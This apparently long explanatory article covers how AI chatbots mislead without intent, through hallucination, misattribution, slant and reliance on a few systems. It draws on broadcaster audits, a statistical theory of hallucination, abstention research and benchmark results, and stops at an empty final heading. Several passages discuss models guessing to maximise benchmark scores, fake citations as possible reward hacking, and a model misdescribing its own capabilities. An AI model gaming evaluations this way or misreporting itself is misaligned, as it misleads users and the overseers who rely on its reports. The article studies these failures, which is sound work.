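# How Generative AI Misleads Without Intent: Convincing Errors, False Attribution, Slanted Training Data and Reliance on a Few Systems

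## What it means for a chatbot to mislead without anyone intending it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and search engines now place similar machine-written summaries above lists of links. Some of these answers mislead readers even though neither the company behind the system nor the person asking wanted them to. An answer can contain a falsehood that sounds right, or credit a claim to a source that never made it. It can also lean towards the views most common in the text the system learned from. Many people use the same few systems, so a fault in one can mislead a large number of readers.

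A single exchange can contain several of these faults. On 4 June 2025, staff at the French public broadcaster Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France sources. The exchange appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists in 18 countries graded chatbot answers about the news for the study.

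Gemini's answer misquoted a Radio France programme as saying "ce n'est pas un coucou nazi, non, non" (roughly, "it's not a Nazi hello, no, no"). In the broadcaster's own transcript, the sentence is in the past tense and lacks the "non, non". Wording with no basis in the source is a hallucination, though this one is minor. The link beside the quotation led to a video from a British newspaper, The Telegraph, that contained none of the information in the answer, which makes it a misattribution. The framing was also one-sided. The answer left out that the Radio France programme was satire, then gave a damning reading of the gesture from a Wikipedia page that it named but did not link. Radio France's evaluator found "zero context, nothing". A system that repeatedly leans the same way is slanted, but one answer is not enough to establish that.

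### From training text to finished answer

Every chatbot is built on a language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model through a very large collection of text and repeatedly adjust it to improve its predictions. The text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), so the model learns what fluent writing looks like and only indirectly what is true. It spells correctly because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can give a plausible wrong date for a stranger's birthday, which follows none. Pretraining can also make the model's output slanted, because some people write far more of the collected text than others, or outdated, because the collection stops at some date.

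Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers, collect people's ratings of its own answers, and score its work automatically. OpenAI argues that the usual scoring lets hallucination persist, because a test that counts only correct answers gives full marks for a lucky guess and none for abstaining, or saying "I don't know". Training can also push the model's answers towards the preferences of the people who write the examples and rate the answers.

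To answer questions about events after its training text ends, the system needs retrieval, which means looking up documents, usually by web search, and giving them to the model along with the question. For breaking news, according to Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the system has to search the live web, weigh sources of uncertain quality, combine accounts that may conflict, and keep the exact details intact. Any of these steps can go wrong. When the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot about bird flu, the answer reported a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC page from 2006. Published corrections do not reliably help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models when it asked about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about those claims.

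In the last step, generation, the model calculates probabilities for the next word from the question, the retrieved documents and whatever it has already written. The system picks a word, adds it, and repeats. Nothing in that loop forces a quotation to match the original exactly. A web address is also text, so a model can write one that looks right but leads to no page, although some products use separate software to add the links.

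In the Radio France exchange, retrieval probably brought in the satirical clip and generation probably altered the quotation. The wrong link could have come from either step. Outsiders see only the finished answer, so they usually have to infer which step caused an error.

### The three faults and their neighbours

A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. It can be a distortion of something a source says. The AI search service Perplexity, answering the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, said Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. He was prime minister for four of those years, and LRT's evaluator suspected that the error came from a source's looser remark that he had ruled for 25 years. OpenAI's definition is narrower and covers only plausible statements that are false. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024),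 guidance on generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word "confabulation" and includes answers that contradict themselves or stray from the user's input. "Hallucination" remains the common term, although the framework also records the fair objection that it attributes a human characteristic to software.

*Misattribution* means crediting a claim, quotation or text to a source that does not exist, does not say it, or did not originate it. The last kind is easy to miss. For example, Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, when ZDF had only reported the view of Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

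Hallucination and misattribution often occur together. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change from workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It did not examine memory, and the figure appears nowhere in it. Claude had hallucinated the finding and misattributed it to the paper. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his own. A single case like this shows that the fault still occurs, but not how often.

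*Slant* is a systematic tilt of answers towards some viewpoints, groups or sources, whether or not any single sentence is false. It is hard to show that a tilt is systematic. Asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Canada's French-language broadcaster that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that the main target was the European Union. The difference may reflect a tilt towards the user's home region, but the answers also came from different products, in different languages, under instructions naming different sources, and one pair of answers is not enough to separate those causes.

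None of these faults requires a lie, in which someone asserts what they don't believe in order to deceive. NIST likewise uses "disinformation" only when an actor has an explicit intent to deceive or harm, and "misinformation" for false or misleading content that people or systems produce or spread unintentionally. Whether a model could have intentions of its own is disputed, but these definitions don't depend on the answer. Disinformation can also become misinformation when a chatbot repeats it. Czech Radio found both ChatGPT and Copilot citing a website that, by its account, the Czech army's secret service had designated as a spreader of Russian disinformation. The site's writers may well have meant to deceive, but presumably nobody at OpenAI or Microsoft meant to deceive the readers who received the material.

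Outdated facts need their own category. In May 2025 Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. In another answer it said NATO had 30 members, not including Sweden, and accurately cited a 2023 news story. By the time it gave that answer, NATO had 32 members, including Sweden. Such statements technically fit the definition of hallucination, since they are false when someone reads them. Unlike an invented finding, though, they were once true, come from real text and can be corrected with a newer document.

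True statements can mislead by what they leave out. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), the EBU study's companion catalogue of errors, describes a ChatGPT answer about extreme weather in 2024, which said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 analysed events. The cited source recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. The answer therefore suggests a share of 11%, when the share among investigated events was 86%. It is also partly false, because the other 190 events were not analysed. A clearer example of omission is a Copilot answer about Chinese exports that drew on an article about a radio debate and relayed only one of the two opposing views.

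### Two hard cases

Gemini produced links to non-existent articles when the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked it whether Trump could run again. If a chatbot correctly answers that the US constitution bars a president from being elected to a third term, but cites a news article that never existed, is that a hallucination?

The claim and the citation should be judged separately. The claim is true, but the citation implies that a certain article exists and supports it, which is false. The citation is therefore both a hallucination and a misattribution. This matters little to a reader who only wanted the fact, but a reader who wanted to check it can't do so from the citation. The false citation can also harm the news organisation. NRK worried that dead links on polarizing topics would make it look as if it had quietly removed articles. The answer would pass a test of the claim alone and fail a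 test of the citation alone. Both results are correct, and combining them into one "error rate" would hide which part of the answer was wrong.

The second case is an accurate summary of one-sided sources. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked Gemini how long Putin had been president, and the answer cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's evaluator objected that these sites don't mention the two constitutional changes that made so long a presidency possible. The choice of documents led to this omission, which can occur even if every sentence matches its source and every date is right, so that there is no misattribution or hallucination. The omission becomes slant if the system keeps choosing documents this way.

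People can disagree even about the omission. The question was "how long", and a reader who wanted a number might not miss the constitutional history. Judging slant always depends on what a good answer should contain. Unlike a false date, which can be checked against the calendar, slant has to be judged against a baseline such as the balance of expert opinion, the range of views in the population or the mix of available reporting, and these baselines can give different results for the same answer.

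### Why reliance on a few systems is a separate risk

Hallucination, misattribution and slant are faults in answers. People's reliance on a few systems changes how far these faults spread, but does not make them more likely.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same question, and any source they might consult has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If each person uses a different source and the sources err independently, about 100 people will be misinformed, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If they all ask one system that gives everybody the same answer, the average is still 100, but there is a one in ten chance that all 1,000 are misinformed and otherwise nobody is, so the standard deviation is 300. In general, for *n* people and an error probability *p*, the expected number misinformed is *np* either way, but sharing one system raises the variance from *np*(1 − *p*) to *n*²*p*(1 − *p*).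 Second opinions also lose their value, because a misinformed person's neighbour will repeat the mistake, whereas a neighbour with an independent source would give the right answer nine times in ten.

Reality lies between these extremes. A chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one run to the next, which makes the outcome less all-or-nothing. But nominally different systems may share training text or an underlying model, and can then show *correlated errors*, meaning errors on the same questions more often than chance would produce. *Monoculture* is the state in which many people or institutions rely on the same system, or on systems built from the same parts. *Homogenization* is a loss of variety in the answers, or in what people write and think after using them. Sharing also has an advantage, since one repair reaches every user at once.

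### Where the concern came from

Researchers worried about unintended effects before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that even a huge collection of web text is not representative. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters then excluded more people's writing. A model trained on such text would reproduce its biases and might amplify them without anyone intending it, and its output would end up in the training text of later models. The paper drew on existing studies and did not measure effects on the public. Its title comes from a further claim, that a language model strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning. Many researchers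 dispute that description of current systems, but the argument about whose writing is in the training data does not depend on it.

By July 2024 the concern had appeared in official guidance. NIST's profile, written for voluntary use under an executive order of President Biden, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. One is confabulation, and another combines harmful bias with homogenization. NIST also warns that a model underlying many products can become a single point of failure. Its note on "algorithmic monocultures" concerns decisions such as hiring and lending, so applying the idea to what the public reads requires separate evidence. NIST conceded that the scale and impact of confabulations are difficult to estimate.

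### Which evidence answers which question

That difficulty arises partly because the public is misled through a long series of steps, and each research method covers only one part of the series.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Derive errors from assumptions about training | Why would such a system produce falsehoods at all? | How often a real product does so |
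| Benchmark tests | Put fixed questions with known answers to models | How often does one model err compared with another? | Whether people ask such questions |
| Audits | Put set questions to a deployed product and grade the answers | What was the product telling users at that time? | Whether anyone believed it |
| Case reports | Document one error and its consequences | Can this happen, and what harm follows? | How common it is |
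| Corpus studies | Examine who and what appears in training text | Which groups, views and sources does the text favour? | Whether the answers inherit the tilt |
| Experiments on people | Show people right and wrong answers and measure their reactions | Do readers notice errors, and do their beliefs change? | How people behave outside the study |
| Usage data | Count who uses which system, and for what | How many people could one fault reach? | Whether the fault occurred |

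## Why language models produce plausible falsehoods: the statistical theory

One statistical explanation of hallucination combines a theorem with an argument about exams. Both come from the research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. The theorem shows that pretraining leads to false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true. The argument about exams explains why post-training, which should remove these errors, leaves many of them.

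The paper's main example is birthdays. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and gave three different wrong dates, even though it was told to respond only if it knew.

### From judging statements to writing them

The proof compares two tasks, writing statements and judging them. It divides all the plausible statements of some kind, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors. The sets contain |*V*| and |*E*| statements, respectively.

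In the judging task, called "Is-It-Valid" in the paper, a classifier labels each statement valid or invalid. Half of the statements are valid, drawn in proportion to how often they appear in the training text. The other half are errors, each equally likely to be drawn.

Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise. The share of the pile that this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate. The theorem ties it to the error rate, which is the share of the model's own output that is false:

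error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ (delta), measures calibration in a narrow sense. For the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, δ is the difference between their total probability according to the model and their total probability in the distribution that the training text comes from.

Suppose the classifier gets 10% of the birthday pile wrong and δ is 0.02. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364, or about 0.003. The error rate is then at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.003 − 0.02, so at least about 17.7% of the birthdays the model writes are false.

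The doubling is easiest to follow if all the classifier's mistakes are true birthdays that it rejects. Valid statements make up half the pile, so mistakes on 10% of the pile are mistakes on 20% of the valid statements. The model gave these statements low probabilities. Because δ is only 0.02, at least 18% of the model's output must be low-probability statements, true or false. The true ones each have a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, or 0.3% of the output, and false birthdays make up the rest of the 18%.

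The doubling is simpler to explain for mistakes in the other direction, where the classifier accepts a false birthday. Each false birthday turns up in the pile with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes each accepted one with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as high.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows when the model gives a low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave its high-probability statements too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the loss, so training tends to make that adjustment. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since a model that gives every statement the same probability also has a δ of zero, although it has learned nothing. In a chart that the paper reprints from OpenAI's report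 on GPT-4, the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

### Facts that appear only once

Calculating the bound requires an estimate of the misclassification rate. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, can't be worked out from other information like a person's name, so the classifier does no better than chance on those missing from the training text. The rate for such facts therefore depends on how many the text lacks, which the paper estimates by counting.

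A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much is missing from a sample by counting what appears in it only once. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species that appear there only once, the next bird has roughly a one in five chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that could come up are missing from it, so a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The facts that appear once only indicate how many are missing. A model could memorise all of them and still get the missing birthdays wrong. The paper describes a calibrated model that does this and has an error rate close to the minimum, so the minimum could not be much higher under the same assumptions.

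The 20% is a rounded figure that holds for very large training sets. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, also subtracts 2/364, δ and a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. Before subtracting δ, the floor is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with a million. With ten thousand, the theorem gives no floor.

Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version in 2024, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It left out questions from users and the option of saying "I don't know". Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, spell out its assumptions. One is that true statements are rare among all possible statements. Another is that, given the training text, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true. This last assumption describes birthdays fairly well but arithmetic poorly, because a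 model can work out sums it has never seen.

Other errors occur when the facts follow a pattern that the model fails to capture. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. The general bound also covers these errors, but better models can remove them, unlike errors about birthdays that nobody wrote down.

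### Why errors survive post-training

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, but the paper argues that the usual right-or-wrong grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including abstaining, earns 0, a guess with probability *q* of being correct has an expected score of *q*. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero.

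OpenAI found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers this way and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold *t* in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of answering is then

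*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading the same guess was worth +0.6. At 80% it can expect +0.2 and should answer.

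Penalties for wrong answers aren't new; the American SAT once used them. The paper recommends that test-makers also state the confidence threshold openly, because a model can't do best under every hidden penalty but might adapt to a stated one. It also recommends changing the main benchmarks, since a few special hallucination tests have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing.

OpenAI's published results for two of its models show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy alone. With *t* = 0.75, gpt-5-thinking-mini would be ahead, scoring −56 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −201. Both would score lower than a model that abstained every time.

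The mathematics shows that guessing maximises the score, but not that developers train their models to maximise it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, suggests a direct link between benchmark scoring and training. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards a model for matching the correct final answer, the same criterion the benchmarks use, so guessing and checking always beats giving up. The study offers this as a conjecture and leaves the training experiment that would test it to others.

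There is also evidence that the pressure from benchmarks isn't overwhelming. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored two points lower on accuracy than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors. *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a LessWrong forum post, raises the same difficulty by asking why, if developers train for benchmark scores, the leading models hallucinate less while their scores keep rising. In the post's repeat of the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both admitted that they didn't have the answer. DeepSeek's default model still invented a date three times in a row, but abstained when the prompt explicitly allowed it to. This was an informal check by someone who had read only the paper's abstract and introduction, but it suggests that developers can reduce this kind of error without waiting for the whole field to change its tests.

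The post also objects that the people and automatic systems that rate answers don't know everything either, and may reward a falsehood because it looks right. Post-training could then encourage false answers even where the model could have given the true one. The paper mentions this only in a note, acknowledging that language models used as graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. The objection adds a second cause of hallucination but doesn't contradict the exam argument. If it is right, penalties for wrong answers will help only where the grader can recognise that an answer is wrong.

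### How far the theory reaches

Assuming error-free training text makes the theorem stronger, even though the assumption looks unrealistic. If a model makes errors even when trained on perfect text, the mistakes in real web text should only add to them.

Some models never err, such as one that replies "I don't know" to everything, one that only recites true sentences from its training text, or a database of fixed answers with a calculator attached. These models are consistent with the bound because they have a large δ. The model that always abstains, for example, gives the same reply every time, but that reply makes up only a small part of the training text.

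A model can therefore escape the bound only by no longer matching its training text, which pretraining penalises but post-training permits. This is why the paper calls hallucination inevitable only for base models, those that have been pretrained but not post-trained. Vempala, OpenAI's co-author on the paper, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

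Using the 2024 assumptions, Das and Srivastava proved that even an uncalibrated model will, with high probability, produce some false statements if it goes beyond its training text, and that adding more training text does not by itself fix this. A useful assistant has to write new sentences, so it can avoid falsehoods only by telling true ones from false ones. The proof rules this out by assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That makes it convincing for birthdays but much less so for questions that a model can reason about.

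Retrieval weakens the theorem because a web page may contain a birthday that the training text lacks. Once the system can look it up, the share of facts that appear only once in training no longer predicts the error rate. The exam argument still holds because, as OpenAI points out, right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. The theory does not estimate how often a system will distort a document it has retrieved, as Gemini may have done with the Radio France quotation. It counts a long answer as one error whether it contains one false detail or ten, and it does not cover answers that mislead by omission.

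*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) identifies another gap. The paper attributes falsehoods to both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer, but it does not separate the two empirically. When a chatbot invents a birthday, we can't tell from the theory alone whether the model had no sign that its answer was a guess, or had one and answered anyway.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a published rebuttal, takes the first view, arguing that a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, has no mechanism for detecting when it lacks a basis for an answer. If so, better tests could only teach it to write "I don't know" in response to questions that resemble training examples answered that way, whether or not its own answer would have been wrong. Researchers can test this claim by checking whether the model's internal activity differs between questions it can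 answer and questions it can't.

### What happens inside a model that answers instead of abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment that measured the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o in its answers and then let the model abstain. Over 1,000 trials, the model abstained more often when its confidence was lower. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the other factors examined, such as the difficulty of the question.

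The signal is often too weak to prevent an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Before a model writes anything, it scores every word or word fragment that could come first. The researchers took the highest score for the start of an answer and subtracted the highest score for the start of an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model favours answering, and the sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

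They used three sets of questions, each including some that had no answer or lacked the information needed to find one. In a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal activity therefore carried information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

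To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each of the network's components. The components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP sublayers, which transform the information at each word. The researchers tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing every dial towards fully on in one run and towards fully off in the next. Most dials moved in the direction they were pushed. Those that resisted belong to what the researchers call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains 5.2% of the components in the median model.

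In this circuit, the components that favour answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. The later components often fail to reverse the margin for answering that has already built up.

Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of the unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of the answerable ones. Even a thousandfold increase did not eliminate the wrongful answers. A small separate program that read the activity of each component chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%.

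These results are strong evidence against the claim that transformers have no such mechanism, since the models contained more information about their limits than their answers showed. They don't confirm the exam argument, though. All ten models had already been through post-training, and the study had no earlier versions to compare them with, so it can't show whether grading caused the imbalance. It also didn't examine wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Kalai's birthday, which has a correct answer that the model lacks.

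### Whether developers have changed how they grade

There is little public evidence of a change. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that scoreboards based only on accuracy dominated the field. In August 2026 *Right Answer, Wrong Method* still described matching the final answer as both the benchmark criterion and the training reward. OpenAI does report abstentions and errors separately for SimpleQA, but reporting errors is different from penalising them in training. Kalai and colleagues published a new version of their paper in *Nature* in April 2026, and in its title they still blamed the practice of evaluating models for accuracy.

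The new version of the paper puts the proposed rule on a different scale, which leads to the same decisions. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), four leading models tested under this rule for the paper abstained more as *t* rose. When *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, all four still scored lower than a model that always abstains.

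Moon's own experiments used twelve saved versions of four small open models. At *t* = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely used the threshold even when Moon put the probability of being correct into the prompt. This is close to what *Incentives or Ontology?* predicted, and a high abstention rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model abstains based on how likely it is to be correct.

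Training can at least partly change this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure to a routine step in reinforcement learning that rescales the rewards within each group of trial answers. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the rescaled rewards are the same whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, so the model has little chance to learn what the threshold means. The team, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance and two universities, removed the rescaling and kept the largest penalties from destabilising the training.

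As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The 81% is still below the 90% that the highest threshold required.

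## Benchmark tests of how often models state falsehoods

A factual benchmark's results depend on which questions the testers choose, what they tell the models beforehand and how they score an "I don't know". All three matter in AA-Omniscience, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The *AA-Omniscience* benchmark began with 6,000 questions in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

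A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then rewrote or discarded the unsuitable ones. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020, because the original question had several possible answers. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because that tested knowledge of a document rather than the subject. To make sure the questions were hard, the team also tried them on models from several developers.

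The models answer from memory, without web search or other tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty is not attempted. The grading can be strict, with "1.5" marked incorrect if the right software version is 1.5.0. It can also be lenient, since a reply that says the model doesn't know and then offers two guesses is graded as not attempted.

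Artificial Analysis reports three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. For *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* unattempted answers, the other two are

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point. This matches the penalty at a confidence threshold of 0.5 in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, but the instructions given to the models omit the size of the penalty.

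### Why the measures disagree

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, leads the current version of the test on accuracy and net score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists it at 79% correct with a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly for which it gave a false answer, was therefore about 57% (12 of 21). Both percentages are calculated from rounded figures, and the true hallucination rate could be from 51% to 63%.

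Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't in the top three for accuracy or net score. It can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, because with so few errors, a higher accuracy would have put its net score in the top three. It rarely gave a false answer to the questions it didn't get fully correct.

The hallucination rate doesn't count the questions a model answers correctly, which is why it can rank models so differently. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the nine questions in every hundred that it now leaves unanswered or gets partially right, it would make as many errors as before. Its net score would rise from 67 to 76, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because all its remaining misses would be wrong answers.

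A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low rate by declining to answer most of the others. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking for the first version of the test was 1%, from the similarly tiny MiniCPM5-1B. Models of about that size got roughly 4% to 7% of the questions right in the early 2026 results. If MiniCPM5-1B got 5% right, it answered about six questions in every hundred, and one of those six answers was false. About 13% of Fable 5.2's answers are false, so the tiny model's answers would be no more trustworthy.

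The net score has its own weakness, because a model can rank high by declining every question. Such a model would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth of 36 in November 2025. The most cautious model tested declined 58% of the questions.

Setting the size of the penalty also means judging how harmful errors are. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% of the questions right. If a wrong answer cost 3 points and neither model changed its behaviour, Fable 5.2 would score 43 and Carbon about 55. Someone checking a drug dose might prefer that ranking to the published one, which might better suit someone preparing a pub quiz.

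### A year of rising scores

Artificial Analysis' launch article for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that only three models scored above zero and that all the others were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. No model led in every domain: Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

In the table, "≈" marks figures calculated from the published ones.

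| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | ≈−10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Early 2026 | 56% | ≈40% | 16 | ≈90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Early 2026 | 55% | ≈22% | 33 | ≈50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | ≈24% | 43 | ≈73% |
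| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1, late 2026 | 79% | ≈12% | 67 | ≈57% |

The two Gemini models had almost the same accuracy, but the newer one abstained more often, so it gave little more than half as many wrong answers and its net score was twice as high. Fable 5.1 made about as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but answered more questions correctly. It scored one point less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which led in September with 44.

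The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. In version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models' scores fell as a result, so this change is unlikely to explain why the top score is higher.

Models memorising published questions doesn't seem to explain it either. At launch the company released a tenth of the questions and kept the rest private. Models that had memorised the public questions should score higher on them, but the average net score across 86 models was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

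### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

Developers also publish results from internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and published a web page comparing it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports the hallucination rates shown in archived copies of the page. The first copies gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 that afternoon the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening OpenAI had changed them back.

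OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and setup, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical document gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't even give the number of test items.

The number of test items determines how much a change of this size means. With 100 items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a drop to 2% could be chance. With 5,000 items, the standard error is about 0.3 points, and the same drop would be unlikely to be chance. Sol's rate fell by a similar amount at the same time, which suggests that OpenAI changed something common to both tests, such as the questions or the grading.

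The figure may not measure false statements about the world. The Next Web (2026) reported it as Astra's hallucination rate, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement doesn't define it and lists it among alignment tests, such as whether the model stays within its authorised scope. According to the same page, Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. A fall from 12.2% to 4.2% is also roughly threefold, so the two results may come from the same test.

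OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a separate test that clearly concerns facts. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than Sol on both counts. The test may favour new models because it uses only cases that older ones got wrong.

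### Invented terms and invented software

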